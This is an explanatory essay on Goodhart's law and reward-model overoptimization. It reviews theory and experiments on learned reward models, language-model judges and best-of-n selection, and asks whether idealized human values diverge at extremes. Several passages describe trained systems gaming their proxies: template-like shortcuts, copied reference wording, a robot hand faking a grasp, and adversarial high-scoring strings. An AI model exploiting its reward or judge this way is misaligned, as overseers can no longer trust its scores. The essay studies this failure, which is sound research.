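### When the worst options have the largest errors

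Majka and El-Mhamdi also analyse a case in which V goes to its lowest possible value. V follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, so it is never below 0. The error is always at least some minimum η, and the chance that it exceeds x for a plan with value v is

exp(−v × ((x/η)^(b−1) − 1))

where b is a constant greater than 2 that sets how heavy the tail is. If v is close to 0, this probability stays near 1 until x is very large. Nearly worthless plans therefore get enormous errors, and good plans get modest ones. Over all plans together, the error follows a power law, and the chance of exceeding x is (η/x)^(b−1).

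As the cutoff t rises, the average V of the selected options goes to zero like (η/t)^(b−1). With η = 1 and b = 4, the correlation between U and V over all options is about 0.65, but among the roughly one in 27,000 options that score above 30, the average V is only about 1/27,000.

Majka and El-Mhamdi point out that V falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, because b is then larger. This seems to reverse the usual lesson that heavy tails are worse, but it happens because they measure optimization by the cutoff, and a lighter tail makes a given cutoff harder to clear. The fraction of options that clear a high cutoff is (η/t)^(b−1), the same expression as the average V. So if n is large and the city keeps one option in n, the average V is about 1/n whatever b is.

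### Two meanings of "weak" and "strong"

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) and Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) define "weak" and "strong" Goodhart's law differently. The 2024 definitions use the correlation between U and V among the top-scored options. Goodhart's law is weak if this correlation goes to zero and strong if it becomes negative. The 2025 definitions depend mainly on where V ends up. Goodhart's law is strong if V goes to its minimum, weak if V stays below some level short of its maximum, and benign if V goes to its maximum while the correlation goes to zero.

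| Case | 2024 term | 2025 term |
|---|---|---|
| V and error normal and independent | Weak | Benign |
| V bounded, error exponential and independent | Weak | Weak |
| V bounded, error a power law and independent | Strong | Weak |
| V falls without limit | Infinite | Strong |

In the third row, V rises and then falls back to its unselected average. This is strong under the 2024 paper's definitions, because higher scores go with lower V during the fall, but only weak under the 2025 definitions, because V never gets near its minimum. The 2025 definitions are more informative about what the city would end up with.

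### Why would the largest errors fall on bad outcomes?

The examples show that V can fall below its starting point if the judge makes its largest errors on bad outcomes, but not that a learned estimate of approval would make such errors. The argument that it would depends on several separate claims.

Data on novel outcomes are scarce. Kwa and colleagues attribute errors in learned rewards to insufficient data, human biases and other factors, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang note that easily collected data are more likely to end up in a training set. A judge of road-safety plans would therefore be trained on many verdicts about crossings and almost none about AI companions, so its errors should vary more on novel plans.

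Larger errors on strange plans make selection harmful only if those plans are also worse on average or the errors are biased upwards. Suppose strange plans were as good on average as familiar ones, and the judge's error on them still had a standard deviation of 3. Above a cutoff of 5, nearly all the selected plans would be strange, but their average V would be about 0.6. The city would lose most of the benefit of selection but still do better than with a random draft.

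People's ratings also depend on how outcomes look. Raters see a description of a plan, so a plan can impress them either by being good or by hiding its harms. For example, the phone app that replaced hospital reporting cut recorded injuries in half. A judge trained on such ratings will learn to score highly whatever impresses people. These errors tend to be overestimates, because whoever writes a plan has a reason to hide its harms but not its benefits. If the judge overrated strange plans by 2 points on average, they would make up 57 percent of the plans scoring above 3, rather than 34 percent.

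The other claim is that value is fragile. Yudkowsky has argued that human values have many parts and that losing even one of them can make a future almost worthless. On this view, an outcome is good only if many conditions hold at once. A traffic plan, for example, has to be safe, affordable, fair, lawful and respectful of people's privacy, and residents who understood it would reject it if it failed badly on any of these.

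If value works like this, a judge that overlooks one condition can only overrate plans, because failing that condition always makes a plan worse than it seems. The judge may still look excellent in ordinary cases, because ordinary drafts rarely fail the condition. Suppose the judge is exactly right except that it ignores privacy, and one draft in 100 violates people's privacy badly. Suppose also that these violations improve plans in other ways, for instance because tracking every car makes enforcement cheap, and add 2 points to a plan's score on average. If scores otherwise follow a standard normal distribution, plans that violate privacy make up about 18 percent of those scoring above 2 and 88 percent of those scoring above 4.

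Neth discusses a result about the most extreme version of this. Suppose the proxy counts only some of the features that matter, every feature costs resources, and every counted feature raises the proxy. Maximizing the proxy then leaves every omitted feature at its lowest possible level, because any resources keeping one higher could be spent on a counted feature instead.

A cap on scores also forces the largest overestimates onto terrible outcomes. If the judge never gives a score above 10, it can overrate a plan by 15 points only if the plan's V is −5 or lower. El-Mhamdi and Hoang observe that a measure may have no long upper tail even when the true goal has a long lower one, though they call their discussion of this speculative. Terrible outcomes won't necessarily get the top scores, since a judge can overrate a disaster by 15 points and still give it a low score.

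### Objections

A judge's errors may have nothing to do with value. For example, a judge may favor long proposals or certain phrases that make no difference to how good a plan is, and then the results for independent errors apply. Kwa and colleagues suggest that it may be possible to build reward models whose errors are unrelated to human preferences. But they think that errors and value are dependent in practice, and that outputs chosen for high error may have features that people dislike. A preference for length can also become harmful under strong optimization, if it leads to a 900-page plan that residents have to read.

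Novel plans also aren't obviously worse. Seat belts and roundabouts were once novel. A judge trained on cautious human writing may even mark unfamiliar plans down, but in the mixture a constant penalty would do little to protect the city. If the judge underrated strange plans by 3 points on average, they would make up about 47 percent of the plans scoring above 4, instead of 90 percent, but still 96 percent of those scoring above 5. The spread of the errors matters more than their average, so to protect the city, the judge would have to give less varied scores to plans it doesn't understand.

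The argument from omitted features also has a gap. Neth points out that pushing every omitted feature to its minimum isn't always bad. Suppose a state has two features, x and y, neither can be below 0, and their sum can't exceed 5. True value is x + 2y, but the proxy counts only y. Maximizing the proxy gives x = 0 and y = 5. This is also the best possible state, with a value of 10, because each unit of y is worth twice as much as a unit of x. Proxy optimization does harm only when gains in the counted features can't make up for losses in the omitted ones. Fragility of value is the claim that many features can't be made up for in this way.

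*The reverse Goodhart problem*, a post on an online forum, offers a more general challenge. Suppose U is a proxy for V that goes wrong under strong optimization, and another possible target is 2U − V. Wherever U overrates a plan by 3 points relative to V, it underrates the plan by 3 points relative to 2U − V. So for every target that strong optimization of U would damage, there is another that ends up higher than U. Since U is a proxy for both targets, the post concludes that people who expect harm must know something specific about human values.

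The reverse of the harmful case can arise naturally. If someone cares about everyone's total welfare and uses the welfare of the worst-off person as a proxy, strong optimization can raise the total faster than the proxy. The post mentions fragility of value as a plausible reason to expect the harmful case, but notes that this reason may not always hold.

Commenters replied that the mirror image, 2U − V, is a contrived target because it was defined from the proxy after the fact, and nobody chose U as an estimate of it. One argued that two quantities need a reason to be correlated, and that a correlation in ordinary cases isn't a reason to expect one far outside them. On this view, without some other reason, such as a law of physics, strong optimization of U breaks the correlation and V falls back to its average.

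The default argument is persuasive, but its conclusion is weaker than it may seem. If V falls back to the average of ordinary drafts, the city loses only the benefit of selecting. Concluding that V ends up far lower again requires the fragility claim, that outcomes far from ordinary ones are mostly bad. This claim is more convincing the further the optimizer has moved. A randomly chosen, untried road-safety plan might be useless or mildly harmful, whereas a randomly chosen reorganization of a whole society would probably be a disaster.

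A more sceptical objection is that without independence the mathematics predicts almost nothing. Kwa and colleagues found that the intuitively obvious ways to weaken the independence assumption make their theorem false. In their counterexample, the judge is noisy only when V is in a narrow band and exactly right otherwise, and strong selection takes V to the top of that band. Putting the band at −2, 1 or 5 can produce any of these outcomes, with errors that are unbiased and light-tailed in every case, so the theory can't be used to predict which one the city will get.

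The objection is correct that the shape of the error's tail isn't enough to predict the collapse in the mixture. But the city could predict the whole collapse if, besides what it knows about familiar plans, it knew only three facts about strange ones: how common they are, how good they are on average, and how far off the judge tends to be on them. It could estimate all three from a few hundred considered verdicts, if it had thought to treat strange plans as a separate kind.

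## What do experiments with reward models and language-model judges show?

Considered human verdicts on extreme outputs are expensive to collect, so researchers who study overoptimization usually use a substitute for V, such as a larger model, an answer key or a stronger judge. They optimize a system against a weaker model and record how the substitute's scores change.

### A large model in the place of people

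Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI established the design for these experiments in 2022 with *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated one reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as the truth and called it the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as better. They then trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels. The gold score stands in for V, and the smaller model's score is U.

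The researchers then optimized a language model's responses to ordinary instructions against U, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning. In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell.

They plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original one. The square root is a natural choice. Moving a normal distribution up by m standard deviations gives a divergence of m²/2 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), so a normally distributed score can rise by at most √(2 × KL) standard deviations. If noise were the only problem, the gold score should therefore follow something close to a straight line in d. The curves they fitted bend:

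best of n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and between reward models. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises and β sets how strongly it bends down. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. If the peak came when choosing the best of 1,000 samples, the gain would be gone when choosing the best of about 50 billion. Under the reinforcement-learning formula, the gain disappears at about 7.4 times the divergence of the peak. That formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

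Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000. They then tested its advance predictions by running the experiment up to n = 60,000, a divergence of about 14 bits, and report that the formulas predict accurately.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their gold scores curved downward less. In reinforcement learning, a single α fit reward models of every size. More training data also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Above that, training on four times as much data helped substantially, but training on the same data four times made no difference.

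The size of the model that writes the responses mattered less than the researchers expected. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a better level, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between U and the gold score was nearly the same. This is mildly reassuring, but only two sizes were tested. The researchers also warn that these models were too weak to manipulate the reward model strategically, and that the researchers' formulas may not hold for systems that can.

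In this set-up, a KL penalty let the system reach a higher U for the same divergence, but the gold score was no better than if training had stopped earlier. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best of n to get the same improvement, so the same divergence corresponds to different amounts of optimization for the two methods. When the gold score is plotted against U instead, the two methods look much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

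### Noise or a changed relationship?

Under independent normal noise, U and the gold score would both rise roughly linearly, with U rising more steeply. Gao and colleagues attribute the difference between U's slope and α to regressional Goodhart. Such noise can't make the gold score fall, so they attribute most of β to extremal Goodhart.

This interpretation is plausible, but a fitted curve can't confirm it. Heavy-tailed noise independent of quality would also make the gold score rise and then fall, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that noise of a different shape could account for the fall. The fitted curves eventually drop below the starting level, which independent noise could never cause, but that part of the curves is extrapolated.

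Suppose developers stop k times during optimization to collect new labels on the current outputs and retrain the reward model. If the constants stay the same and the distances add up, the reinforcement-learning formula predicts an extra gold score of β × d × ln k. Retraining recovers some of the loss due to β because the reward model keeps learning about the region that optimization has reached, but it doesn't reduce the regressional loss.

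Methods that train a language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, show the same pattern of overoptimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the formula used for reinforcement learning accurately described how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's output to a human-written answer. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

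However, an imperfect proxy does not always produce this hump. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a review, describes work by Khalaf and colleagues on optimization at the time of use, in which the true score can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions.

### Small problems where the truth is known

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) used artificial worlds small enough for a computer to work out the effect of any strategy exactly, so they could measure the true reward directly. The worlds were grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, branching trees, and randomly connected sets of up to 512 states. In each world they drew two random reward functions and treated one as the true reward. The proxies were weighted mixtures of the two, so some were close to the true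 reward and others had little to do with it.

The true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3 percent of 30,400 data points. This figure counts any fall, however small, and depends on how the researchers generated the worlds and proxies. The pattern is common in such problems, but the figure isn't an estimate of how often it would occur with a language-model judge.

The explanation is geometric. Each strategy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The possible points form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction through that solid. As optimization gets stronger, the strategy moves in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face, then slides along it. Sliding still improves the true reward if the proxy and the true reward point in nearly the same direction, but if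 the angle between them exceeds a critical size, the strategy can end up at a corner where the true reward is lower.

As in Garrabrant's circle, the fall comes from the limit on which options are possible.

### How heavy are the tails of real reward models?

Errors that are independent of quality lead to very different outcomes depending on whether they are light-tailed or heavy-tailed, so Kwa and colleagues tried to find out which kind real reward models have. They tested two open models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens each. They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens generated by Llama 7B-chat.

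Starling's scores for the model-written text were approximately normal, with a longer tail on the low side. The smaller model's scores for random tokens were also approximately normal. Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to interpret. The high end was heavier than a normal curve's, and one outlier could have indicated a heavy tail, but the Hill estimator, which measures how slowly a tail falls, was consistent with a light one. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the model-written text because a chat model is a more realistic starting point than random tokens.

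But a sample of 16,000 would probably miss rare, enormous errors like those of the nearly perfect judge.

Kwa and colleagues therefore also searched for high-scoring strings directly, running 1,000 rounds of a method developed to find strings that defeat a chatbot's safety training. The best string scored 2.24, while Llama's own text averaged 0.33. The natural log of the probability that Llama would write this string was about −1,340. A model that wrote it 1 percent of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would have a divergence of about 13.4 nats, or 19 bits, and would raise the average score by only about 0.02. A model that produced only the best one in about 600,000 of Llama's responses would have the same divergence but raise the average score far more.

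The search thus found no way to get an enormous score with only a tiny KL divergence, which would make a KL penalty fail. A more powerful search might find one, since there are far too many possible strings to check them all.

These experiments all measure U, while the theorems concern the error X. Kwa and colleagues argue that a light-tailed U is strong evidence for a light-tailed X, because V and X could both be heavy-tailed only if their extremes cancelled out, which they consider unusual. But light tails don't make selection safe, as the mixture of familiar and strange plans showed.

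If real reward models have light tails, the fall in gold score that Gao and colleagues saw is puzzling. Kwa and colleagues attribute it to the dependence between error and quality that they expect in practice. They also allow that a better search might find heavy tails in open reward models, or that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors while the open ones don't.

Independent light-tailed errors can make the gold score level off, as exponential errors do, but they can't make it fall. So if the fall is real, the errors are dependent, heavy-tailed, or both. Dependence seems the most likely explanation, but nobody has shown it for the models in question.

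### How much optimization can the training data support?

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the amount of training data affects overoptimization. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* and test it with much larger models. They use a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion.

Their theory treats each response's gold score as a draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The divergence K limits the average gain to σ√(2K). The data impose a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and give no information about any others, so a system can at best find the highest-scoring compared response that suits the prompt. If a fraction p of responses suits any given prompt, the average gain is also at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

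The smaller limit applies, so Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the divergence grow with the logarithm of pM, which means each doubling of the data justifies about one more bit of optimization. In their idealized model, going further with the best possible proxy would waste effort but do no harm, because that proxy gives each response exactly its expected gold score given the data. Real proxies are not guaranteed to do this.

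The experiment used proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, it generated 8,192 responses and applied best of n for n up to 8,192, or 13 bits of selection. The highest gold score that each proxy reached grew roughly like √(ln M), with an R-squared of 0.992 for the smallest proxies. At that size, this fit can't be distinguished from a curve in ln M (0.990), but linear growth in M fitted badly (0.571). The rule also held with a softer method that approximates a KL penalty, and when noise reversed about a third of the labels.

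The result suggests that more data alone won't easily solve the problem. Increasing the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000, a factor of 500, increases √(ln M) by a factor of only 1.4. These fits describe the height of the peak but not the size of any fall beyond it.

### Training against a language-model judge

Many developers now train models against a judge that scores each response on a rubric, or list of criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a model trains against the same judge for a long time. The training judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model. Every 20 steps, the researchers also used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to score answers from the model being trained to a separate set of questions. Sonnet is a stronger judge from a different company and costs 20 times as much to run, and the researchers treated its scores as the gold standard.

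On medical questions, the gold score and the training judge's score both rose at first. The gold score of a system with 8 billion parameters peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72 percent, widening the gap from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, the gold score fell much more steeply, by 21.5 points from its peak to about 46 percent by step 600. The table gives the peak and the average over steps 400 to 600.

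| Size of system | Medical, peak | Medical, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| 4 billion | 27.9 | 23.2 | 63.2 | 41.6 |
| 1.7 billion | 19.8 | 16.3 | 50.3 | 34.4 |

By the late stage, each of these systems was earning more than 92 percent of the available reward on its own training questions, so no one could have detected a problem from that number alone.

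The stronger judge also makes mistakes, and Yang and colleagues discuss whether these could explain the result. If it were only stricter than the training judge, its scores would be lower throughout but wouldn't fall as the training judge's scores rose. Its errors could still change as the system's style changes. Yang and colleagues think this is unlikely because the system's answers became more uniform and template-like, and the criteria that the training judge wrongly marked as met pointed to the same shortcuts.

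They also tried leaving out a random 30 or 50 percent of the criteria at each training step, so that no single shortcut would always work. This raised the 8-billion system's late science score from 50.4 to about 57, but the gold score still fell by 16 to 18 points from its peak.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a larger fall in a legal-reasoning experiment. Researchers trained a model on a proxy reward and compared its answers to 320 held-out questions before and after training. Accuracy fell by 0.43, with 141 answers changing from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right. The answers grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. But the proxy was a poor guide to accuracy from the beginning, with a correlation near zero throughout training, so this case doesn't tell us much about judges that match the truth well on ordinary cases.

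### Picking the best of many checkable answers

Mathematics and programming have answers that a computer can check, so researchers can measure correctness at every level of the judge's score. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, do this with the formula

average V of the best of n = ∫ Q(u) × n × u^(n−1) du, for u from 0 to 1

where Q(u) is the average correctness of answers whose score is at quantile u, so that Q(0.99) describes answers that outscore 99 percent of the others. The factor n × u^(n−1) is the weight that best of n gives to each quantile. At n = 64, nearly half the weight is on the top 1 percent of scores, and at n = 256 about 92 percent is. Correctness can fall as n grows only if Q turns down somewhere near the top.

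They applied this to public data with 32 responses to each prompt, covering four language models and five kinds of task. Across 65 combinations of task and reward model, failures at the top were rare, and all of them were in code generation.

A further test used four reward models to score 256 generated answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. When the reward models were given both question and answer, correctness never fell by a statistically reliable amount. When one of them, Tulu, was given only the answer, correctness peaked at n = 4 and was about 6 percentage points lower by n = 256. The answers it scored in the top 1 percent were correct less often than a random answer. Masking the question's text instead of removing it caused no reliable fall, and neither did removing the question on an easier set of mathematics problems.

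These results temper the more alarming ones, because ordinary reward models, used as intended on checkable problems, mostly kept helping. But the main comparison stops at the best of 32 answers, or 5 bits of selection. Gui and colleagues also prove that a fault confined to the top fraction δ of scores has almost no effect until n, the number of answers compared, approaches 1/δ, so a pool of 32 can't reveal faults that only one answer in a million would trigger. Unlike reinforcement learning, best-of-n selection also can't make a very rare answer common, which probably explains part of the difference from the rubric experiments.

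Their measure of what happens at the top of the score range predicted where limiting n would help, but ordinary ranking accuracy predicted it about as well, which goes against a simple reading of the tail theory. An ordinary test of the judge may therefore be informative enough when selection is mild.

When quality can only be right or wrong, it is also easy to see how the error might depend on quality. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives a formula for the case where the scores of right and wrong answers follow two normal distributions. Suppose right answers average higher scores, but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out. Best of n then helps at first, until n is large enough for the best-scored wrong answer to catch up with the best-scored right one. That happens at roughly

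n = exp((difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²))

If right answers score 1 point higher on average and the standard deviation for wrong answers is larger by 0.3, the formula gives about 260 answers as the point where wrong answers catch up. If the standard deviation is larger by 0.2, that point is about 270,000 answers. An ordinary accuracy test would hardly detect the difference between these two cases, but it determines whether selection goes wrong among hundreds of answers or hundreds of thousands. The formula is only a first approximation, and accuracy doesn't peak exactly where wrong answers catch up.

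### Judges that can't separate good candidates

Strong selection can also fail to improve quality without lowering it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) describes a system that converts images of tables into text, with a judge commenting on each attempt so the system can try again. The researchers ran eight rounds on sets of 476 and 272 tables and compared every attempt with a fixed correct version. The system produced better attempts, but the judge failed to pick them out.

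As in the normal model, a judge can agree well with people over a wide range of outputs and still be of little use for choosing among a few similar ones.

Rewriting the judge's instructions to improve it can run into the same limits. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes six rounds of tuning a judge of code quality against 54 repositories that experts had labelled. Tighter definitions and stricter rules didn't get the judge past a ceiling. Only making it write its reasons before its score did, and even then it matched the experts' labels exactly just 52 percent of the time. An earlier attempt tuned the judge on 10 cases, and the judge fitted those cases better than it fitted human judgment in general. The paper also reports that where the judge disagrees with the task, self-improving agents drift towards whatever the judge rewards, because points are easiest to gain there.

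*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a prompt change that raised a system's score for matching reference explanations from 23 to 80 percent because the system copied the reference wording. Its precision in identifying defects didn't improve.

### The measurement that is missing

A direct test of the theory would measure how the error U − V is distributed at its extremes, and whether its spread changes with V. Nobody appears to have published such a test for a judge of open-ended text. Kwa and colleagues measured the tail of U instead, and *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates the shape of that tail separately for each prompt. *Best-of-Tails* also uses "heavy-tailed" for scores that crowd together near a fixed maximum, which is not what the term means in the theorems.

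Gui and colleagues come closest to a direct measurement by plotting correctness at each quantile of the score. The curve reflects both the error's tail and its dependence on quality, but doesn't separate them. They suggest plotting how quickly the scores of wrong answers thin out at the top, which would show the tail. They also study errors that grow as quality falls, but only in theory and in artificial data. In the artificial data, normally distributed errors that were largest for the worst options produced a reliable fall in the selected option's quality in four of six settings. In the worst case, the selected option was worse than a random one. One judge that failed in this way still ranked pairs of options correctly 83 percent of the time.

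The gold-model experiments could fill the gap with little extra work, at least for the gold model they use in place of human approval. Aouad and colleagues had both a proxy score and a gold score for about a million responses. Putting the two scores on the same scale and subtracting one from the other would show the error's tail and its spread at every level of gold score. They report the distribution of gold scores for four prompts, each with a longer tail on the low side, but they don't report the distribution of the error.

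### What the substitutes leave out

If G is the gold score, the judge's error splits into two parts:

U − V = (U − G) + (G − V)

The experiments measure only the first part of the error, the gap between U and the gold score. Suppose the winning response has a U of 3 and a gold score of 1, but informed people would give it −1. The experiment would measure an error of 2, when the real error is 4.

The second part could be large where it is hardest to notice. Gao and colleagues trained their proxies on the gold model's labels, so the proxies would tend to learn its mistakes, just as the city's judge might share the residents' errors. The gold score could then keep rising after V had started to fall. The gold model could also err in the other direction, by underrating a good answer in an unusual style.

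The raters behind these models aren't ideal observers either. Gao and colleagues point out that people can choose options that only appear to be what they want. In one experiment, a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. Gao and colleagues' set-up can't detect such failures, because it starts from the gold model's labels and includes no information about what people intended.

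Experiments that check strongly optimized outputs against new human ratings would remove one of these layers, but they seem to be rare. None of the 2025 and 2026 experiments above made this check. The medical questions come closest because physicians wrote the criteria, but a language model decided whether each answer met them. Answer keys avoid the problem entirely for mathematics, but correctness is much narrower than approval.

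The options are also very different from the city's. Aouad and colleagues limited responses to 1,024 tokens, and about a third of their prompts were about coding. A reader can take in all of such an answer and foresee most of its consequences, which isn't true of a plan like the AI companion. Pools of answers to everyday prompts may also contain few options of a different kind, which caused all the damage in the mixture of familiar and strange plans. The strongest selection in the best-of-n experiments was the best of 60,000, or about 16 bits, compared with the 117 bits a planner could reach in the idealized case by choosing paragraph by paragraph.

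## Do different versions of idealized approval agree at the extremes?

Experiments that use a gold model have a definite target because the model returns one number for each answer, and the theorems about tails also treat V as a single quantity. But people's idealized approval depends on what they learn, the order in which they learn it and who they were at the start, and changing any of these might change the verdict. If it does, part of the gap between a judge's score and V would remain even if the judge made no mistakes.

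### One word, several rankings

Scott Alexander's 2018 blog post *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* applies Lewis's observation about tails to the meaning of words. It begins with surveys of happiness. Scandinavian countries come first when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, but Latin American countries come first when people report how much positive emotion they feel. Australia does very well on low rates of depression, and African countries lead on how meaningful people find their lives.

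Happiness is still a meaningful idea, since everyone agrees that a healthy millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain. Alexander imagines a child who learns the word from examples like these. Those examples fit several definitions equally well, so they don't determine which one she has learned. If someone later asks her to compare a Finn who is satisfied with life but feels little positive emotion with a Costa Rican in the opposite position, she will have an opinion, though it may come from accidents in how she learned the word.

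He draws two people's concepts of happiness as a red line and a green line through the same cloud of countries, with happiness increasing along each line. On the red line, Finland is at 5 and Costa Rica at 4. On the green line, Costa Rica is at 5 and Finland at 4.5. Both people say Costa Rica is happier than North Korea, and they might agree on 99.9 percent of such questions without noticing that they mean different things by happiness. A line of best fit between the two wouldn't resolve their disagreement, because it assumes both quantities are measurable and exactly equally important.

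Alexander thinks morality works the same way. Under utilitarianism, religious ethics and rule-based ethics alike, stealing from the poor is wrong and charity is good, because people accept or reject moral systems largely by how well they fit such cases. At the extremes, he writes, following utilitarianism would mean filling the universe with rats on heroin, and following religious ethics would mean having everyone sing praises inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

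Alexander doubts that the ellipse picture covers moral systems. People with very strong arms still have fairly strong grips, so the best option on one measure is a good option on the other. But a religious believer would find a universe converted into euphoric nervous tissue abominable. Alexander compares moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco area that share a track for several stops and then go to opposite ends of the map. His own morality amounts to following all the lines at once, so after they split, every direction violates part of it.

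### Which idealization?

In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives reasons to doubt that full information would settle which line is right. He examines the view that something is valuable for a person if, and because, an idealized version of that person would value it. This had been roughly his own best guess about what value is.

A version of Carlsmith with truly full information would need a mind far larger than any human's. He calls this being "galaxy Joe" and imagines that it wants to create vast patterns of light that compute something he has no concept of. Galaxy Joe tells him that it would be a terrible mistake to create a world of happy puppies instead. Carlsmith asks whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or has become an alien, and he isn't sure the question has an answer.

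The order of learning may matter too. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods and regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who knows this can regard the book either as brainwashing or as revealing a more compelling way to live, and will take the second view after reading it. Two copies of a person could read the same books and have the same experiences in a different order and end up with different values.

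The city would face this problem with the plan to give every resident an AI companion. One group of residents might live with a companion for a year and then study the arguments about manipulation, while another might study the arguments first. Both groups end up with the same information, but the first may have grown attached to the companions and the second may have learned to distrust them. Their verdicts, V1 and V2, could therefore differ even though both groups are fully informed and have reflected well.

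Carlsmith considers three ways to single out the correct procedure:

- **Facts alone.** These don't determine how much weight to give to simplicity, empathy or common sense when a person's intuitions conflict.
- **The person's present views about how to reflect.** These may conflict as well, and if they decide everything, the person can never be wrong about them.
- **The views the person would have after idealization.** This is circular, and almost any procedure can pass the test. Someone whom a procedure had turned into a paperclip maximizer would be glad to have gone through it.

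It is also hard to say when reflection is complete. If the standard is what ten copies of a person would conclude after a thousand years, someone can always ask why not use a hundred copies and a billion years.

Yudkowsky's proposal allows for some disagreement. He expected that different starting definitions of an extrapolated wish might settle into different stable endpoints or essentially the same one, and he was willing to accept several endpoints as long as people ended up somewhere good to live. Where people's extrapolated wishes don't converge, the system should leave the options open. In an example from Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, if people's extrapolated wishes agree that nobody should be eaten by a paperclip maximizer but disagree about pizza toppings, the system should prevent the first and stay out of the second. The article treats a complete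 lack of agreement as a reason to suspect that the extrapolation was built badly.

Yudkowsky's answer works well if the disagreements are about minor preferences, such as pizza toppings. The forum post *CEV* argues that "the more we extrapolate, the harder coherence becomes", and that it would be better to find what humanity wants in common before extrapolating. Alexander's argument also suggests that the largest disagreements will be about the largest changes to the world.

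Carlsmith expects that hardly any plausible idealized version of him would want to fill the universe with helium, eat as many bricks as possible or torture cats. Even if all of them rejected these things, they could still disagree about what to create instead.

### Two versions with a correlation of 0.95

Suppose a judge estimates V1 perfectly, so the planner always picks the draft with the highest V1. V1 and V2 each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over ordinary drafts, and their correlation is 0.95.

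If V1 and V2 are jointly normal, the expected V2 of any draft is 0.95 times its V1, so the city loses little by having picked the wrong version.

Now suppose the normal relationship holds only until V1 reaches 3, which about one draft in 740 exceeds. Above 3, the expected V2 falls by 2 points for each additional point of V1. So few drafts score above 3 that the correlation over all drafts still rounds to 0.95.

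| Drafts | V1 of the chosen draft | V2 if jointly normal | V2 if they oppose beyond 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| 1 million | 4.9 | 4.6 | −0.9 |
| 1 billion | 6.1 | 5.8 | −3.3 |

In the last column, the draft chosen from a million is worse on V2 than a random draft. The mathematics is the same as in extremal Goodhart, with V1 as the proxy and V2 as the goal, except that here neither has a better claim to be the goal. Residents who had reflected in the second way would call the chosen draft a failure, even though those who had reflected in the first way would call it the best of the million.

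Even if the city could collect both kinds of verdict, a test on 1,000 drafts would include only one or two from the region where the versions diverge. These figures depend on where I assumed the divergence starts and how sharp it is, and nobody knows either value for real idealizations.

### A missed target and an undefined one

Each version has its own error, U − V1 or U − V2, and the two errors differ by the gap between V1 and V2. If a plan deserves +4 on V1 and −4 on V2, any single score will be off by at least 4 points on one of them. A score of 0 would suggest that residents wouldn't much care about the plan, although they would have strong views after either kind of reflection.

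If there is one definite target and the judge misses it, the city can improve matters by collecting more considered verdicts, especially on strange plans. Without a single target, the extra verdicts only give the city a more precise measurement of whichever version of idealized approval its procedure happens to produce.

The city could look for signs of this by randomly dividing 600 residents into two panels of 300 and giving them the same briefings in a different order. If individual verdicts on a plan have a standard deviation of 1, chance alone would make the two averages differ by about 0.08, so a gap of 0.5 would show that order matters. The gap might close after a year of discussion, so it wouldn't prove that the target is undefined. Close agreement after a weekend also wouldn't prove that the panels would still agree after a century.

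Many of the worst mistakes don't depend on which version of idealized approval is used. The phone app that halves recorded injuries without preventing any would disappoint informed residents of every kind, so a judge that scores it highly is wrong under every version of V.

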